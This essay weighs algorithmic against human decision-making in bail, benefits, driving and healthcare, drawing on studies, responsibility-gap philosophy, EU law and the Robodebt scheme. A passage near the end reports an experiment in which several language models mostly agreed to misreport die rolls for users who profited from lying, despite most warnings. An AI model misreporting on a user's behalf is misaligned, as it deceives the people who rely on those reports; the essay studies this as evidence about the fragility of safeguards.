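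The judges and the algorithm disagreed most about the defendants who looked most dangerous. Judges released 48.5 percent of the people whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent. Of those released, 56.3 percent missed a court date, 62.7 percent were arrested for a new crime, and 4.8 percent were arrested for murder, rape or robbery. These outcomes suggest that the judges did not know anything reassuring about them.

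Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated letting the algorithm make every decision. They estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. The court could get some of these gains while also jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants. In separate records from 40 large urban counties, the estimates were smaller, at 18.8 percent less crime or 24.5 percent less jailing.

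People usually quote these figures, but they are less secure than the comparison between lenient and strict judges. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm released people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to assume that those people would behave like released defendants with similar files. The 40 defendants in the invented example show how this assumption can fail. Kleinberg and colleagues report that the gains remain even under fairly extreme assumptions about the information available to judges but not to the algorithm.

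"Crime" also has an unusual meaning in the New York results. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the main result, a reduction of a quarter, refers to missed court dates. The researchers found similar improvements for other offences, including violent ones.

Inconsistency seems to be part of the reason the judges did poorly. Kleinberg and colleagues trained another program to predict whether judges would release each defendant, then simulated releasing defendants, starting with those it rated most likely to be released. These simulated decisions were better than the judges' own, even though the program had less information. Apparently, something only the judges could see, such as a defendant's clothes, or something about the judges themselves, such as their mood, made their predictions worse. Manchanda and colleagues found good explanations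 for some odd-looking rulings in Texas, but in New York the judges' departures from their usual pattern did more harm than good on average.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues expect courts to use algorithms as aids, and say they are not suggesting that algorithms make the decisions. Whether this works depends on when judges reject the algorithm's advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies this in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation but can override both.

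A strict judge will have fewer released defendants who misbehave because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. They too faced the problem of selective labels, since the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed. They addressed it by extrapolating across judges.

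For example, suppose that among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80 percent see 10 percent of those released misbehave, and judges who release 90 percent see 11 percent misbehave. If the trend continues, a judge who released everyone would see 12 percent misbehave, which is an estimate for the whole group. The estimate could be wrong if the last few people in jail were much more dangerous than the trend suggests. Angelova and colleagues tried several ways of extrapolating and got similar results.

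"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90 percent of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. The other 10 percent of judges were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overrode it.

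The better and worse judges used the information in the files in much the same way, but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges said they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the worse judges said they put more on demographic facts such as race. The worse judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant whose case they had heard was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

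A few judges notice things that the algorithm misses and use them well. This is some of the best evidence that practical wisdom can be seen in decisions, but it also suggests that the skill is rare, even among professional judges.

Letting only the good judges override the algorithm could work better than following it everywhere, but only if the court can identify those judges accurately enough. Suppose, to invent figures that fit the average, that 10 of 100 judges reduce misconduct by 2 percentage points when they override, and the other 90 increase it by 2.9. If every judge hears the same number of cases, following the algorithm everywhere removes the average increase of about 2.4 points. Letting the ten good judges override it reduces misconduct by another 0.2 points. But if the court chose ten judges and only five were good, misconduct would be slightly higher than with no overrides.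 About six in ten of the court's choices would have to be right for the policy to help.

Choosing the good judges would be hard, because they resemble the others in age and experience, though fewer of them have worked in law enforcement. Still, Angelova and colleagues reject a single rule for every court. They cite work by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, among others, as showing that strict guidelines can do harm when people differ in ability, and that courts may need more nuanced policies. For instance, a court could follow the algorithm only in the kinds of cases where its judges reliably go wrong.

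In practice, algorithms have changed little in most courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, finds mixed evidence on whether algorithms predict better than judges. On the separate question of whether judges decide better with an algorithm's help, it finds at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions. This is partly because judges often override the advice, so even an algorithm that is more accurate than the judges may not change their decisions.

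### Agreement about what is bad

In driving, hardly anyone disputes that a crash is bad and that a serious injury is worse than a scratch. If the taxis have fewer injuries of every kind, they do better on any reasonable view of how many broken legs are as bad as one death.

A bail score measures much less of what matters. A missed court date may mean that a defendant fled the state or that his bus was late. Jail also does more damage to some people than to others. Suppose two men have the same score, but one would lose his job after a week in jail and the other is retired. An algorithm designed only to prevent the most missed court dates for a given number of jailings would treat the two men the same. A judge who releases the worker and jails someone slightly less risky will look less accurate than the algorithm, but she may have made the better decision.

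One reply is that bail judges are legally required to consider only the risk. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail for this reason, and they warn against drawing the same conclusion about sentencing, where judges must also consider punishment, deterrence and remorse. This reply defends their study well as a test of how well judges follow the law. It is less helpful to a court deciding which arrangement is morally better, because the law may leave out things that matter.

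The size of the simulated gains partly offsets this. If a court could jail 40 percent fewer people with no more missed court dates, many workers and parents would stay out of jail, even if the algorithm never considered jobs or children. Someone who still preferred the judges would have to think they were very good at sparing the people whom jail would hurt most. Neither of the two bail studies measures this directly, but judges who often jail low-risk defendants ahead of high-risk ones seem unlikely to have that skill.

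### What "better than humans" leaves open

Waymo compares its taxis with all human drivers in the same areas, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right comparison for judging whether the taxis make the streets safer. Someone deciding whether to take a taxi or drive home sober would need a comparison with sober drivers.

Comparing the taxis with sober, attentive drivers instead of average ones probably does not change the result for serious injuries, because those drivers would need a rate about 95 percent below the average to match the taxis. It might change the result for police-reportable crashes. Using the figures of Teoh and colleagues, a driver with a third of the average crash rate would do about as well as a Waymo car, and in San Francisco a driver would need to be only about 35 percent safer than average. Waymo tests its software in simulations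 against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. But nobody knows how many miles real people drive unimpaired and attentive, so their crash rate can't be calculated.

Newer cars also help people drive more safely. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The taxis had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models. The study counted only two injury claims against the taxis, so the exact percentages mean little, but newer cars do not seem to account for the difference.

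Waymo's taxis can request information from a human agent when they encounter something confusing. Waymo has therefore shown that a car with human support is safer than a person driving alone. The judges in New York also had help, a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist, so Kleinberg and colleagues compared their algorithm with judges who already had a simple one.

The task matters just as much, and Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets in cities with little snow and leaves out freeways. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the cars are safer "on a limited scale". Other companies do not publish enough mileage data to calculate their crash rates, so Waymo's record is not evidence about driverless cars in general.

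Waymo's crash record is only partial evidence of how its cars will perform in a new city. Jang suggests predicting a city's crash rate by averaging its own record with the record elsewhere, and giving its own record more weight as the cars drive more miles there. In the four cities Jang studied, the city's own record received a weight of between 12 and 46 percent, so most of the estimate still came from elsewhere. For a city with no record, the estimate would depend entirely on the city's similarity to the others. Each software update also changes how the cars drive, and Waymo has since replaced the versions that drove most of the 271 million miles.

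The same caution applies to a court that wants to buy a risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most courts use simple statistical formulas, not algorithms like the one Kleinberg and colleagues built. In New York, a simple formula also did better than the judges, but by a smaller margin than that algorithm. A court elsewhere would need to test the particular product it was buying, using its own defendants.

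A court that used a program to make bail decisions would also need to keep testing it. Both bail studies depend on many judges making different decisions about similar people. If one program replaced all the judges, that variation would disappear. To learn what the people in jail would have done if released, the court would have to release a few of them at random, including some whom its own program considered dangerous.

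## Responsibility and what is owed to the people decided about

A system can have a better record than people and still make mistakes. Waymo's taxis have injured people, and the program in the benefits office would wrongly refuse 500 claimants a year. One of those claimants might ask who is responsible, why she was refused and how she can get the decision changed. If nobody can answer her, she has lost something that the number of errors doesn't measure, and premise 3 may be false.

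### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias named the worry that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. Matthias argued that we can fairly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to act differently in light of them.

With ordinary machines, somebody usually meets these conditions. The user knows from a manual or common knowledge what the machine will do, and this gives her control of it. If a man burns down his house with a candle that works normally, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users do not expect candles to explode.

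Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory are different. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error, and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor until he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer did not program this behaviour and could not have predicted it, and by the same reasoning, neither could the people who run the building. Matthias adds that better engineering would not remove such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

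Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers an autonomous weapon that does something we would normally call a war crime. Its designers built it to make its own choices, so it seems unfair to blame them for what it chose. The officer who ordered its use did not choose the victims, and Sparrow writes that blaming officers would sometimes make them responsible for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). Sparrow thinks we cannot hold the machine responsible either, because nobody can punish it.

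Put together, the two arguments run roughly as follows:

1. Someone is responsible for a harm only if she could foresee and control what caused it.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot foresee or control everything it will do.
3. The user cannot do so either.
4. The machine is not something we can hold responsible.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm it does.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to stop using learning machines, so he concluded that society would have to face the gap. Sparrow added the premise that a war can be fought justly only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using the weapons would be unethical.

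The argument does not cover every system without agency. The bail formula adds up points that anyone can read, so a court that adopts it can work out in advance what result it will give for any file. Matthias draws a similar contrast between older programs, whose rules engineers can inspect and correct, and neural networks, where engineers can only infer what the network has learned by observing how it behaves.

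### Whether there is a gap

The benefits office can foresee that its program will wrongly refuse about 500 claimants, though not which ones. That may be enough to make it responsible. A woman whose dog has bitten people is responsible for letting it run loose, even though she cannot predict when it will bite again. Matthias himself allows, in a footnote, that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

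The office can be responsible for choosing the program without being to blame. If it tested the program carefully, and the alternative was 800 wrongful refusals, it chose reasonably. A claimant may then lose her benefit although nobody acted badly, but this can also happen without learning machines. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars with a 20-minute signal delay and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society shares the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

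Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps. A gap in culpability, Matthias's main concern, arises when we cannot fairly blame anyone. Roughly, a gap in moral accountability arises when people cannot explain a system's behaviour to those it affects, one in public accountability when public bodies cannot explain it to citizens, and one in active responsibility when engineers do not see it as their job to prevent harm. The benefits office could close the last three gaps even if nobody deserved blame for a particular refusal.

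The philosopher Daniel Tigard notes that people often treat locating responsibility as a condition of both permissible medical practice and just war. He has argued elsewhere that technology creates no special responsibility gap, because our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with it. Peter Königs asks those who worry about such gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they would be so bad.

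Another reply, which Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, is that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to accept "blank check" responsibility for what military robots do. Victims would then have someone to hold to account, and the volunteer could hardly complain of unfairness. However, agreeing to take the blame is not the same as deserving it, and a general might pass that responsibility to a junior officer who could not easily refuse. The officer would then be what researchers call a "moral crumple zone", a person who unfairly absorbs the blame for a machine.

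Sometimes the responsible people are hard to hold to account because they are powerful. The Irish Times (2023) reports Matthias's later view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can ignore the rules. Better theories of responsibility would not help much with this.

### How much a clear line of blame is worth

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, moral considerations conflict so badly that whoever decides is left with a moral "taint". For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may be haunted by her choice for years, even if she could not have made a better one. It might be kinder to let a machine choose. But Danaher also describes "retribution gaps", in which people want to punish someone but find only a robot, which is not an appropriate target.

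In the benefits office, we can ask how many wrongful refusals are worth accepting to have someone to blame. Suppose that we could rightly blame an official for each of the officials' 800 errors, but could blame nobody for the program's 500. Let *b* be the fraction by which having someone to blame makes a wrongful refusal less bad. The officials' errors are then as bad as 800 − 800*b* refusals with nobody to blame. This is below 500 only if *b* is above 0.375, so the officials are better only if having someone to blame makes up for more than a third of the harm of losing the benefit.

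Most of the officials' errors are probably honest mistakes. If we could rightly blame someone for only 200 of their 800 errors, the officials' total would be 800 − 200*b*, and *b* would have to be above 1.5. It would then be better for a claimant to lose her benefit through an official's fault than to keep it, which is absurd.

Blame is also useful, since people take more care when they expect it. If a software company became careless because nobody would blame it, the program would make more errors, and the office should count them. Compensation matters too, but the office can pay it without finding anyone at fault.

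Sparrow could reply that responsibility is a requirement in war, regardless of the number of deaths. Read strictly, though, this requirement would also seem to rule out ordinary guns and aircraft, which sometimes malfunction and kill people when nobody is at fault.

### Semler on moral agents without feelings

Even if a system could deserve blame, people might have reasons to keep some decisions for themselves. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, Semler (2025) imagines future systems that respond to moral reasons but have no experiences. Semler rejects Indifference, the view that we should not mind whether one of these systems or an equally competent person makes a moral decision.

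She assumes that only conscious beings have interests that count morally. If so, we could not wrong one of these systems, even though it could wrong us. It would also feel no emotions. It might keep its promises because it knew that broken promises upset people, but it would never feel guilty about breaking one.

This would limit our relationships with such systems, because friendship and love require feelings on both sides. It would also limit how we could hold them responsible. Semler compares them to a company that spills oil because of how it is organized. The company can pay compensation and change its safety procedures, but people also want someone to feel bad about the spill, which a company cannot do.

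Her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025), applies this argument to particular jobs. In one example, a mechanic must decide whether to move a customer up the queue because she needs to get home to her sick cat. The customer needs only a working car and fair consideration of her request, so a system without feelings could decide. In another, a military commander must decide whether to send a soldier on a mission that might kill her. Semler thinks this commander should be human, because members of a unit need to feel they are in it together and the commander should feel the weight of the decision.

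She also thinks that jurors should be human. A jury is supposed to consist of the defendant's peers, and an unfeeling system could never be in his position or take part fully in blaming or forgiving him. A system could carry out a single medical screening, but a patient in long-term treatment might reasonably want a doctor who can relate to her emotionally.

A bail judge who sees each defendant for a few minutes has little more of a relationship with him than a mechanic has with a customer. But like a juror, she uses the community's power against one of its members, and she could be arrested herself. So Semler's argument gives some reason to want a human judge, though perhaps a weaker reason than it gives to want human jurors.

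Semler holds competence constant in all her examples, so they do not show how many more mistakes we should accept to have a human decide. An innocent defendant might well prefer unfeeling jurors if they were less likely to convict him.

### Systems that are not agents at all

Existing systems have neither feelings nor moral status. Semler concludes that any decision unsuitable for an unfeeling moral agent is also unsuitable for these systems. She gives a separate argument against leaving important moral decisions to systems that are not moral agents.

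Semler's example is Camilla, an executive who must dismiss one of two employees but has no time to choose between them. She could leave the choice to her assistant manager or to an AI system, and either would choose the person she would have chosen. Semler thinks it would be wrong to use the system, because dismissing someone should be a moral action and the system can only produce behaviour.

Suppose the system selects Fabiana, who thinks it has made a mistake. If the assistant manager had chosen her, she might have claimed that he wronged her and demanded an apology or compensation. But the system has no duties, so it can harm her without wronging her, just as the wind can when it knocks someone over. Semler considers the objection that Camilla wronged Fabiana by using the system, and replies that this would be a different wrong. Fabiana's complaint is that she lost her job by mistake,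 but Camilla is responsible only for how she delegated the choice.

This leaves out the company, though Semler accepts elsewhere in the thesis that corporations can be genuine moral agents. If they can, then the company dismissed Fabiana, whatever method it used to select her. If it owed her a fair decision and did not give her one, she can demand an apology and compensation for the dismissal itself. A benefits office can be answerable for its refusals in the same way.

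An institution might try to avoid responsibility by saying that the software is too complicated for anyone to be responsible, which is called agency laundering. To be properly answerable, the institution has to treat every refusal as its own decision. It must be able to explain why the refusal was right, and reverse it if it was wrong.

### A right to a human decision

Semler claims only that we have reason to prefer human decision-makers in some contexts, and treats it as a separate question whether this reason could support a right. Some people make the stronger claim that everyone has a right to a human decision. The difference matters for premise 3 because 300 fewer wrongful refusals can outweigh a reason to prefer officials, but a right is supposed to protect a claimant even when overriding it would benefit other people.

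In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq examined possible grounds for such a right, including accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and the effects on everyone else. He concluded that none of them justifies a general right and proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In the simplest sense, a risk score is well calibrated if its predictions match how often the outcome occurs. For example, of every 100 defendants with a predicted 20 percent risk of failing to return to court, about 20 fail to return.

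Huq is probably correct that people have no general right to a human decision, since few would object to a machine that approved every valid claim. But calibration does not protect people individually. A well-calibrated program could still refuse a claimant because a clerk had mistyped her date of birth. She needs a way to learn why the office refused her, point out the error, and have someone correct the decision.

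### Being heard, getting reasons and appealing

A claimant who only wants to correct her date of birth does not need a person to listen, and an online form might even work better than an interview. But some people also want to tell their story to someone who understands what they are going through. If Véliz is right that a being without feelings cannot care about anyone, only a person can meet this need. The listener need not make the final decision, but for the hearing to be genuine, the listener must be able to influence that decision, perhaps by adding facts to the file or sending the case for review.

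Reasons can explain what produced a decision or show that it was justified. The bail formula perfectly explains its results. One man was detained because his two missed court dates and one pending charge added up to five points. A judge's explanation may be less reliable, since the judges in the war-crimes experiment did not mention the defendant's character even though it seems to have influenced them. But the formula does not justify jailing someone for scoring five points. The court has to justify that, and it can do so without a person deciding each case.

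Linna and Linna (2025) stress in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that every step of a judicial decision must be justifiable, so that the parties, appeal courts and the public can examine it. They think current techniques still fail at tasks that require discretion and transparent reasoning. A language model could write a persuasive justification that had little to do with how it reached its answer. An appeal court could still check whether the justification was sound, as it does with a human judge's opinion, but it could not tell from that justification whether the model would treat the next defendant the same way.

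Knowing the reasons for a decision is often not enough to challenge it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a loan applicant who learns that a lender refused her because of her short credit history and high debts. She understands the decision, but she cannot check the lender's data or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Even if she could, she would still need somewhere to take her complaint, clear standards for judging it, and a remedy if she won.

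Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. People who got at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those who got none succeeded in one of 11. He warns that this does not show that access causes success, since people with strong cases may be more likely to get it. His coding may also exaggerate the difference, because in borderline cases he counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such people would probably have done better anyway.

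Stewart proposes letting people test a system by changing the facts and seeing whether the result changes. A claimant could find out, for example, whether the program would have paid her if she had included a specialist's report. The company would not have to reveal how its software works, but dishonest claimants might use the test to learn what to say.

An appeal must go to someone, or something, that can reach a different answer. Running the same program again on the same file may only repeat the mistake. An independent program could catch some errors, but if the rule itself is wrong, someone with authority over it has to decide whether to depart from it. For now, that means a person acting for an institution that will carry out the correction.

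Appeals also affect outcomes. If half of all wrongly refused claimants appeal, and reviewers overturn 80 percent of those refusals, appeals correct 40 percent of all wrongful refusals.

| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals at first | Left after appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Officials, with appeals | 800 | 480 |
| Program, without appeals | 500 | 500 |
| Program, with appeals | 500 | 300 |

An office that brought in the program and abolished appeals to save money would have slightly more wrongful refusals than before. The table's figures depend on reviewers being equally good at correcting both kinds of error, which may not be true if they tend to trust the program.

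### What European law requires

The European Union's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), comes closest to a right to a human decision. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or national or EU law authorizes it with suitable safeguards.

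Where the exception for contracts or consent applies, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. So even under Article 22, an organization may often let a program decide first, as long as a human reviewer will look at the case on request. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if officials genuinely consider each refusal that a program recommends. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Article 22 would not cover the bail court, because a separate directive governs the use of personal data in criminal justice.

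The EU's AI Act instead regulates the systems. It classes many systems as high-risk, including ones that assess claims for public benefits or help judges apply the law. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act does not require a person to make every decision, and the overseers might not catch many errors.

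These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as benefits and justice, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

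### What people accept

Earlier research found that people generally dislike AI making moral decisions. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people mind less when AI only enforces moral rules that others have already agreed on. In the first four experiments, participants read about a company that had put either an AI system or a human executive in charge of enforcing ethical standards, for example in its factories.

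Participants responded better to companies that used AI. In the first experiment, they rated their willingness to buy the company's athletic shoes at 4.88 out of 7 when an AI system enforced the standards and 4.53 when an executive did. They seemed to suspect the executives of hidden motives. In an experiment about a bank, they rated such motives at 4.36 out of 7 for the human and 3.02 for the AI system.

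The last experiment asked 302 people to choose directly between a human and an AI on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher numbers favoring AI. The average was 46.9 for enforcing agreed rules and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be. People were about evenly divided over enforcement but clearly preferred a human to decide what the rules should be. The earlier experiments suggest stronger support for AI, perhaps because each participant in those saw only one of the two options.

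The benefits program is closer to the enforcement role, since lawmakers have already decided who is entitled to payment. Whether the same is true of bail depends on how much discretion the law gives the judge.

Public acceptance does not show that using a system is justified. People may trust an AI system because it has no wish to get rich, but the company that chose and configured it may want to. They may also reject a system that would treat them better than officials do. The participants were judging companies as customers, and nobody asked the factory workers whether they wanted an AI system to check their working conditions.

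The consent of the person affected is more relevant. Semler allows that Fabiana might prefer that an AI system decide whether she keeps her job, and thinks this choice should be up to her and not to Camilla. A benefits office could offer claimants a similar choice between the program and an official. Those who chose the program could not easily complain that no person had decided their claim, provided they understood the choice and could still appeal.

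## The risks of relying on such systems in high-stakes roles

A claimant who lets the program decide her claim trusts that it will do as well next year as it did in the office's tests. Before a system goes into use, the office has little other evidence of how it will perform. But institutions have relied on systems that seemed accurate or efficient and then did serious harm, for reasons so varied that no single test would have caught them all.

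### Targets that stand in for something else

Many American health systems offer extra nursing time and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. The help is expensive, so they use algorithms to choose who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

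The hospital automatically selected anyone whose risk score was in the top 3 percent. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

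The algorithm predicted, without using race, how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and the hospital treated this as a measure of need. Sicker people generally cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, perhaps because they found it harder to get to appointments or had less trust in doctors. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

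A hospital that made the obvious check, comparing the scores with the next year's bills, would have found little wrong. Among patients with the highest 5 percent of scores, actual costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with diagnoses and blood tests instead.

The researchers then trained new algorithms on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health.

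A low error rate supports premise 2 only if the test counts the errors that matter to the people affected. The benefits office could easily miss these errors. If it counted how often its program agreed with past officials, a program that repeated all their decisions, including the wrongful refusals, would get a perfect score.

### The same mistake in every case

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare recipients who had been overpaid. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry, explains that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year.

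Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits in the second half. Averaging her income over the year assigns $1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. She then appears to have hidden $13,000 of earnings while claiming benefits, and she receives a demand for money she does not owe.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records the government's admission that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on income averaging. The government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,070 each. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for an inquiry, estimates that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for repayment, often through private debt collectors. The government promised to refund about $751 million,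 according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

Some of these people may have owed some money, since the court's finding concerned the legal basis of the debts, not the correct amount in each case. But The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reports that the inquiry identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices, and that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was confident there had been other similar tragedies.

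Averaging is simple arithmetic and does not require machine learning. A confused official could have made the same mistake with her own claimants, but her colleagues' decisions would have differed, and somebody might have asked why. Once averaging became the standard method, people with uneven earnings across the country faced the same error.

Averaging could also have passed a badly chosen test. The average is exactly right for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so a trial on such people would have found no errors. But people who move on and off benefits are much less likely to have steady earnings. A test predicts how a system will perform only if it includes enough of the people on whom the system might fail.

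### A thousand officials or one program

In another invented example, 1,000 officials each decide 100 cases a year. Each official has a 1 percent chance of getting all 100 wrong, perhaps by misreading a new rule, and otherwise makes no mistakes. The expected number of wrong cases is 1,000 a year. If the officials fail independently, the standard deviation is 100 × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 315, so most years will have between 700 and 1,300 wrong cases.

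Suppose one program decides all 100,000 cases each year and has a 0.5 percent annual chance of the same failure. The expected number of wrong decisions is only 500 a year, but on average the program will get every case wrong in one year out of 200 and none wrong in the other 199.

The program halves each person's risk, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, so anyone who cares only about her own case has a reason to prefer it before she knows how the year will go. Someone who prefers the officials must think that errors are worse when they happen together. The bad year comes once in 200 years and has 100 times as many wrong cases as a typical year with the officials. The officials are therefore preferable if a wrong decision in the bad year is, on average, more than twice as bad as one in a typical year.

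A program that makes fewer errors than human officials could easily leave more errors uncorrected. Suppose the office can correct 2,000 cases a year on appeal, and everyone with a wrong decision appeals. The office would correct nearly all the officials' errors. In the program's bad year, it would correct 2,000 errors and leave 98,000, an average of 490 a year over 200 years.

However, an office can correct identical errors all at once. Australia eventually reduced all the debts it had raised through averaging to zero, without deciding hundreds of thousands of separate appeals. The program is morally better if the office would promptly correct its errors this way. If the office would instead defend the program and make people appeal one at a time, the officials are probably better, even though they make twice as many errors on average.

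The risk also depends greatly on how soon the office stops a failing program. The table is for a program that decides cases at a steady rate and has a 0.5 percent chance each year of starting to fail.

| Time before the office stops the program | Wrong cases in one failure | Average per year, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1,900 | 10 |
| One month | 8,300 | 42 |
| One year | 100,000 | 500 |
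| Two years | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Three years | 300,000 | 1,500 |

If failing officials go unnoticed for a year, they make an average of 1,000 errors a year. In that case, the program loses its advantage if the office takes more than two years to stop it.

A total failure should be easier to find in a program than among officials. Checking ten of the program's cases at random each week would reveal it in the first week, but doing the same for each of 1,000 officials would require 10,000 reviews a week, about five times as many cases as they decide. Real failures are seldom total, however. If the program went wrong in only 2 percent of cases, a weekly check of ten would find no errors in about 82 percent of weeks.

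Noticing a failure may not be enough to stop it either. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government persisted with it until November 2019, almost three years later. A later government's statement, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, accuses ministers of ignoring concerns from victims, public servants and legal experts, though the ministers' political opponents wrote it.

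The example is somewhat unfair to the program because real officials do not fail independently. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, cite a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 percent longer after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. In another, immigration judges were 7 percent less likely to rule for an applicant when it was 10 degrees hotter outside. A misleading memo from head office could also cause all 1,000 officials to make the same mistake.

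The office could also give half the cases to each of two programs. The expected number of errors would still be 500, but a failure would usually affect 50,000 people instead of 100,000, and a sudden difference between the two refusal rates would help reveal it. This works only if the programs are independent. If two companies trained their programs on the same flawed records, both programs might make the same mistake.

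### Conditions that change after testing

From 2003 until November 2019, New York City used the same tool to recommend which defendants to release before trial. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who helped develop its replacement, report that the old tool showed signs of miscalibration by race, so the same score could indicate different levels of risk for different groups. It recommended release for 41 percent of white defendants and 32 percent of Black defendants.

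The tool may have been well calibrated in 2003 and then gone out of date, or it may have been flawed from the start. Either way, a court could not have learned from a 2003 test how well the tool worked in 2019.

The evidence is clearer for language models, where the model itself often changes. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had four models report die rolls for people who earned more for higher numbers and wanted the models to lie. They tried three warnings, ranging from a general reminder about fairness to an outright ban on misreporting, and put each one either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's request.

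GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat under all six versions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly kept cheating under every version except the ban at the end of the request. A company that had tested the general reminder on GPT-4 would have lost its safeguard when it upgraded to GPT-4o.

People also change their behavior once they learn how a system works. If the benefits program tends to approve claims that include a specialist's report, more claimants will get one, including some who are not entitled to the benefit. The report will then be weaker evidence of entitlement than it was in the test.

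An office can deal with some of this by retesting the program regularly and after every update. Between tests, the office is assuming that nothing important has changed.

### Whether better design would solve the problem

Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that algorithms fail because people build and deploy them badly, not because of anything inherent in the technology. They blame "shoddy construction" for much of algorithms' disappointing record in American criminal justice. A review they cite found that the predictions of 19 risk tools used in correctional facilities were moderately accurate at best.

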